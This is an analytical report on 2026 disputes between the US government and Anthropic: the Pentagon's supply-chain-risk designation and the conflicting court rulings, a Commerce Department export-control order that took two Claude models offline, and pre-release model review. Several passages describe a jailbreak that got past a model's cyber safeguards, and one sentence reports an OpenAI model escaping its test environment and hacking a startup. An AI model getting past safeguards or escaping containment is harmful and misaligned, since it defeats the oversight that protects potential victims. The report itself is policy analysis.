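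The pilots therefore gave the Pentagon almost no financial leverage over the labs. Fortune (2026) reached a similar conclusion when Anthropic lost its contract in February, noting that the company was on course for at least $18 billion in revenue that year. The calculation omits models that agencies buy through cloud companies and contractors, as well as the classified agreements, whose value is not public. But even if the true total were ten times the pilots' ceilings, it would be 2 percent of the two labs' revenue.

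The government has stronger holds on the labs that don't appear in these figures, such as the security clearance. Only the government can grant one, and Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. A lab without a clearance cannot do classified work directly. Clearances also give the labs some bargaining power, because the Pentagon can't quickly replace a cleared supplier with an uncleared one. The May agreements reduced that power by adding suppliers.

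A lab's concern for its reputation can help or hinder the government. Official criticism can put off the lab's other customers, but accepting the Pentagon's terms can also hurt the lab, because labs compete fiercely for researchers and some researchers dislike military work. Fortune reported that many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

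The government's strongest leverage over the labs is through their other customers and suppliers, many of which are defense contractors. If the government makes these companies choose between the Pentagon and a lab, the lab can lose far more than its own military sales, and could even lose access to the computers it runs on. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and provide much of its computing power, and both signed the May agreements with the Pentagon.

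## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military's contractors to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and strike it without a person deciding. Anthropic sued, and by the end of September two federal courts had reached opposite conclusions about why Hegseth acted.

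### The negotiations

The talks began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The fullest account is in the August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which relies mainly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. From December 4 to March 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, traded emails and draft contract language about the two that remained.

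Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also thought that in surveillance work it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and he argued that Congress had written the surveillance laws without AI in mind. On January 15 he told Michael that Anthropic's proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. But Anthropic also held that giving up the two limits would contradict its values. Improving the model might resolve the technical objections but not this one, so Pentagon officials had some reason to expect the dispute to last.

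Two episodes added to their distrust. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The court papers do not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's competence. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

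Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and AI weapons in democracies. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars." Privately, Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The meeting of February 24

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on February 24. According to the company's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the military. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

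He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, and bar it from working with the military, anyone affiliated with the military, or any other agency. Or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

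These threats rested on opposite premises, since a designation would imply that Claude was too dangerous for military systems, and compulsion that the military could not do without it. A defender of the Pentagon could reconcile them, because a military that relies on a product has good reason to fear a supplier who might withhold it. The threats were also consistent as a bargaining tactic, because each gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing.

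The two measures would have had very different effects on who controls AI. Under the Defense Production Act, the government would have set the terms on which a lab supplied its model, which is close to state command. A designation takes away the government's business and some of its contractors' business, but the lab can still sell to everyone else.

On February 26, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, saying he could not do so "in good conscience." He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

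### From social media posts to a formal designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Claude would get six months to phase it out. Trump wrote that if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time, he would make it comply, "with major civil and criminal consequences to follow."

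A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, but said Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. Taken literally, the ban covered business that had nothing to do with defense. A company making aircraft parts could not have used Claude to answer its customers' emails. Amazon and Google might have had to stop supplying Anthropic with computing power.

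Agencies began obeying the same day. The General Services Administration removed Claude from its AI service for federal staff, and the government's personnel office blocked access to it. State Department employees soon told one another to cancel everything with Anthropic. The nuclear weapons agency sent stop-work orders. The agencies were acting on a social media post, since the government had issued no formal instructions to carry it out across all agencies, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

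Michael then gave the formal justification in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party." He said the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, and again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

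Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received two letters about it the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all military systems within 180 days, by September 1, and extended the ban to contracts with defense companies.

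### Two laws and two courts

There were two letters because Hegseth had used two laws. Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that a global computer industry left the military open to attack through its own equipment. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
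| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the government may do | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Bar an agency's contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Findings it must make | The step is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
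| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none beforehand | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the need is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Anthropic had to split its case because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to actions taken under § 4713. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, reported that the company petitioned that court on March 9. Anthropic sued in San Francisco the same day over Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under § 3252.

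Neither law gave Hegseth the power to impose everything he had announced on X. Section 3252 covers only sensitive national security systems. Section 4713 covers more of a contractor's work for the Pentagon, but not its other business.

### Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction that stopped the measures before her while the case continued. The order, which a forum user reposted in full as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, opens by calling the disagreement over military AI an important public debate. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, according to a brief by the Industry Trade Associations (2026) supporting Anthropic.

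On August 27, Lin decided most of the case for Anthropic without a trial. By then the government had given up its most alarming claim, Michael's warning that Anthropic might have a back door into military systems. The company had shown that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. To update a deployed model, Anthropic must train a replacement rather than send out a patch, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers then test the replacement. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

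The remaining argument, that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular, rested largely on the company's public criticism. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic under the First Amendment and had violated the Fifth Amendment by punishing the company without first giving it a chance to respond.

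Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet § 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, that Hegseth had not followed the required procedure, and that his decision was arbitrary. Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was a "secondary boycott" that no statute allowed. The government's behavior since March also counted against it. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities, and according to news reports, the NSA and NASA were soon deploying it. Officials who feared sabotage by Anthropic would probably not have wanted the company's newest model for sensitive work.

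Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers and ruled in favor of some agencies that had done nothing relevant or had taken only interim steps. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

### The D.C. Circuit's rulings for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchasing during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced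 AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness." The judges did agree to hear the case quickly.

The panel's split was visible at the May 19 hearing. Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, told the lawyers she could not "for the life of me" see any evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, pressed Anthropic's lawyer on whether judges could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

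On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas's opinion starts from the restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The argument over the overseas operation had also left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. Katsas and Rao thought these facts gave "ample support" for excluding Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from its contractors' work on them.

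Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate." Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority took the word to mean skillful operation or control, without implying a bad motive, and took "deny" to mean declining to allow. It focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," in a passage quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that sided with Anthropic.

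Henderson answered that Congress was worried about deceptive and subversive acts. She pointed out that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk as soon as it can enforce a contract limit that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. "Maliciously" modifies only one item in the statute's list, which supports the majority, but it is hard to sabotage a product without ill intent, which supports Henderson. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, found that Congress's statements about the law supported Henderson's narrower reading.

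The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to object. The judges based their free speech ruling on the order of events, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it business, and the talks continued after Amodei's January essay. Hegseth acted only after the company refused the contract term. Henderson did not decide this question, because she thought the statute gave Hegseth no power to act.

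### How far the courts really disagree

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| Is a supplier with usage limits a supply chain risk? | No | It can be, whatever its motive |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it needed one beforehand | Yes, a hearing afterward was enough |
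| Other measures | Trump's order and the ban on contractors' dealings were unlawful | Not before the court |

Both rulings could be right about the statutes, which are worded differently. One covers "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system, which is a poor fit for an American company that openly states its conditions. The other gives the government more latitude because it covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product.

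The two rulings are harder to reconcile on motive. The D.C. Circuit's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's speech alone had not provoked the Pentagon. But in the memorandum Hegseth relied on, Michael listed the company's hostility in the press among the things that increased the risk. The refusal was clearly the trigger, and the criticism probably made the punishment harsher. This would also explain why Lin saw retaliation more readily than the appeals court, since she was judging a ban on every contractor's dealings with Anthropic, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems, and the appeals court was judging a narrower exclusion.

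The claim of urgency is also open to doubt, because Hegseth wanted Claude to stay in military systems for up to six more months. The Pentagon would answer that suddenly removing software during a war is also dangerous. That justifies a slow removal, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't have had a few days to respond first.

### What was in force by December 2026

The exclusion under § 4713 remained in force, so the Pentagon could refuse to contract with Anthropic and could bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) explained that Lin had struck down the § 3252 designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings. Defense contractors could therefore use Claude in their civilian business, and civilian agencies could buy it. National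 security agencies might still hesitate because of the termination rule in NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with all its active judges ("en banc"). It argued that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed a panel that had sided with the executive, but three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant few such requests. It is unclear whether the government has appealed Lin's August judgment as well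 as her March injunction.

It is unclear whether the military still uses Anthropic's models. The deadline for removing them passed on September 1 while the § 4713 exclusion was in force, so officially Claude should be gone from Pentagon systems. The most likely exception is the NSA, which might still be using Mythos under a waiver from NSPM-11, though much of the agency's work is secret. Other offices may have missed the deadline because many contractors had built Claude into products they sell to the government.

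### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument for its "any lawful use" clause is that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how to fight a war. Even a supplier with good judgment can be a problem if an officer has to call it mid-operation to ask for an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Katsas called the possibility of an "overly constrained" model shutting down during an important operation "deeply sobering."

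This is a strong reason to stop buying Claude but a weaker one to call its maker a security risk, since the government had another way to end the relationship. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, a column on administrative law, observed that it could have used ordinary purchasing channels. Ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from other contractors' products, but the Pentagon could have dealt with that by writing a condition into their contracts. Lin found nothing in the record showing what less intrusive measures officials had considered, although the law required them to conclude that none was reasonably available.

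Anthropic's best argument is that declining a job is different from sabotaging it. The company stated its limits openly, offered to help the Pentagon replace it, and had no way to interfere with a model already in use. Customers can avoid such a supplier by not signing the contract. If the government can also label the supplier a threat, other companies will be more reluctant to explain their objections. The briefs in the D.C. Circuit suggest that many people shared this worry. Fifteen supported Anthropic, and only one, Thayer's, supported the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

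The real-time call is the weakest part of Anthropic's position, if Michael's account is accurate. A commander can plan around a model's limits before a battle if the rule is fixed, but an exception that depends on the company's decision that day gives the company some say in an operation, even if it intends to help.

### Refusing a product and commanding a lab

Throughout the dispute, nobody made Anthropic change Claude. The company kept its two limits and decided for itself what to train and whom else to sell to. The Pentagon chose not to have the product and won the right, for now, to keep it out of its supply chain. Each side was able to refuse the other, as we would expect if labs were autonomous. But Anthropic lost much more than a contract. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, as Reuters noted, and hurt its reputation before a planned stock market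 listing.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity would have changed that result by cutting Anthropic off from every cloud company, bank and investor that also does business with the military. If the ban had stood, the government could have destroyed a lab without owning it or giving it orders, and the threat of that would have worked much like a command. Lin's ruling against the ban may therefore matter more for the labs' independence than the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the Pentagon's own supply chain.

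The D.C. Circuit's reasoning still gives a defense secretary considerable discretion over other labs, all of which train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's safety stack can block a military user's prompt, which "denies" a function more directly than Anthropic's contract terms did. A later secretary in a dispute with OpenAI could presumably call the company a supply chain risk.

An order to build a different Claude would also raise the question of compelled speech. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argued that the Pentagon's demand would have required new models that would carry out surveillance and autonomous attacks. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled for a website designer who didn't want to make wedding sites for same-sex couples, holding that the government may not compel a company to create expression it objects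 to. The argument is weaker if the existing Claude would have done the work once the contract allowed it, and Lin described the two limits as purely contractual. It would be stronger if the government ordered a lab to retrain a model that refuses.

No court had to decide that question, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. When the government stopped Anthropic from selling two models to the public in June 2026, it used export controls instead.

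## The export-control order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter, and within five hours the company switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. Most customers could use neither model again until July 1. The US government had never before forced a frontier model off the market, and Lutnick did it without a hearing or a published rule.

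### Claude Mythos Preview

The government's alarm began on April 7, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to sell to the public. The model had turned out to be extremely good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

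The same skill helps both people who repair software and people who attack it, so Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through a program named Project Glasswing. Eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, got access at the start, along with more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. InfoQ (2026) reported that the model had found 23,019 issues by June, including 6,202 of high or critical severity.

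On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision, but Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said the company had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out."

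Officials soon wanted a say in who else got the model. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic denied being short of computing power. The administration later approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, but Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, attribute these details to the Washington Post. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. By early June the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency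 export controls.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers to block dangerous cyber tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak," a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. They urged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's frontier models.

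The next day, a Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or take the models down. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by 10 p.m., though Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### How an is-informed letter works

Most export controls are public rules. The Commerce Department lists an item, and any company that wants to send it to certain countries must apply for a license. BIS, the department's export control bureau, can act faster by privately notifying one company, in an "is-informed letter," that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers,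 and a public rule often follows.

Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, including those in the United States. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This makes sense for industrial secrets, since an engineer who learns a manufacturing process in California can take the knowledge home. "Foreign person" broadly means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order applied to a customer in Paris, a Canadian on a work visa in Texas and some of Anthropic's own staff.

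Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship. Many requests also come through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's legal guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points to internal tools and autonomous agents that send prompts on behalf of many people. Mistakes carried criminal penalties, so the only safe way to exclude foreigners that evening was to suspend access for everyone.

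Officials probably meant to block Fable 5 for Americans too. Export law gives Commerce no direct power over what a company sells to Americans, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government deliberately used export controls to cut off their access. The demand to take the models down supports this argument, because it came before the letter and made no distinction by nationality. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) also cites an official who said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

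### The legal authority

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both examine these provisions.

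The second provision is a poor fit for a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for applying the provision to all foreigners regardless of country. The first provision has a procedural problem. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology.

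More fundamentally, someone who uses Fable 5 may not receive an export at all. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks it.

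The government's best reply is probably that access to a model can leak some of its abilities through distillation, in which someone sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak because the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that risk doesn't make object code a deemed export, the risk of distillation shouldn't make access to a chatbot one. Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter controlled the models and did not mention their answers.

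Commerce would have a much better case if Anthropic had sent the model weights abroad, even though the administration had dropped the AI diffusion rule's controls on weights. According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not cover chatbot access. If he is right, Anthropic took its models down for customers the order did not reach. But no sensible company would test that reading when being wrong could lead to a criminal case.

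No court has settled the question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, so a challenger mainly has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left a judge little to decide. Anthropic had sued the Pentagon in March for blacklisting it, but it negotiated over the export-control order instead of suing.

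### Two accounts of the cause

A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness," according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, and that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. One official complained that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. People close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. They also said the first call included no details, only a demand to take Fable 5 down.

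Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that later tests supported this view. Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

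Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic says CAISI, Commerce's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about this jailbreak, because nothing published shows that it unlocked the abilities that had caused the alarm in April.

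Officials still had some reason to worry about future jailbreaks. Anthropic admits that perfect resistance is probably impossible, and it expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. A government that considers those abilities too dangerous for the public might reasonably object to relying on safeguards that are expected to fail. But that is an argument against releasing any model this capable, and it would apply equally to OpenAI and Google.

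The officials' explanations also changed. On June 12 one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own cyber defenses. Over the weekend David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return as soon as possible. Anthropic could fix the problem, but it had no control over the government's defenses. The quarrel over the Glasswing list may explain the severity of the order better than the jailbreak, since officials had been losing trust in Anthropic for weeks and the NSA already wanted controls.

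In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary license applications, so Commerce can ban a model worldwide with less outside review than an application to export a single machine would receive.

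### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by June 14. The first talks ended two days later without a deal, but the two sides kept meeting, and Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Power the government kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License needed for every foreign person | The same | The order lasts until BIS changes or rescinds it |
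| June 26 | No license needed for approved organizations and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's foreign staff | No change | Lutnick can alter the list of organizations at any time |
| June 30 | No license needed | No license needed | Commerce can reimpose controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

The June 26 letter let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It gave the government a direct say in which individual institutions could use a commercial product. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

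Anthropic made one technical change, adding a new classifier trained to catch Amazon's technique. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time and passes the request to an older model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company lost business but did not change Claude. In June, however, it changed what customers could do with a model over a flaw it considered minor, because the government would not otherwise let it sell the model.

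Lutnick based the withdrawal on Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious use. Anthropic's own announcement was more specific. The company promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what weaker models can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard the technique is to find. Amazon's report would have scored low on the first measure.

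On the night of the shutdown, the company wrote that the government should have the power to block dangerous releases under a statute, with a fair and open process based on technical evidence. It later called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Congress has not passed such a law. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that in July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked a startup.

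### How strong the government's hand was

For eighteen days the government came closer to state command than in any other episode so far, at least over who could use a model. Anthropic had been able to turn down the Pentagon's contract terms and the informal request to pause the release, but it could not ignore Lutnick's letter. The threat of prosecution was enough because a lab has to comply with such an order before it can dispute it. The government did not need to own shares in the company, invoke the Defense Production Act or, as far as outsiders can tell, have clear statutory authority.

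Secrecy added to the pressure, because the letter did not specify the security concern and the public could not read it until Bloomberg published it on June 16. The withdrawal letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic's customers had no part in the dispute and no say in how it ended. Going to court might not have brought relief much sooner, since Judge Lin had taken 17 days to grant Anthropic an injunction against the Pentagon in March, almost as long as the export-control order lasted.

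The government may have reversed the ban quickly because it got what it wanted, or because the ban was doing too much harm. There is evidence for both. Anthropic made its promises, and a Commerce spokesman cited the two weeks it took to reach the first deal as proof of the government's speed. But the shutdown took a defensive tool away from American security teams, and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. It also undercut Trump's campaign to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in his administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the program's strategy no longer mattered to decision makers. A longer ban, or one on several labs, would do more harm. That makes the power better suited to short interventions than to running the industry, and officials still had to rely on Anthropic's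 engineers to fix the problem.

It is much easier for the government to threaten a ban than to impose one. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order that set up the voluntary framework for sharing models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. When a congressman asked Kessler in July whether the government could make the next lab come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow that path.

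## Government review of new models before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up the process that Kessler wanted labs to follow. A lab with a model that is unusually good at cyberattacks can let officials examine it and agree with them on who gets it first. No law requires this, but when officials asked OpenAI later that month to hold back a model, it did. Critics on both the left and the right now argue that the government is licensing AI models without admitting it.

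### The draft that Trump wouldn't sign

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, officials began looking for a broader arrangement than CAISI's voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, met technology companies and trade groups late that month. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described one plan under discussion that would have required the Pentagon to test any model used by federal, state or local governments.

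In early May, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to have their models tested, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter that CAISI soon had to take the announcement down while the White House worked out its own order.

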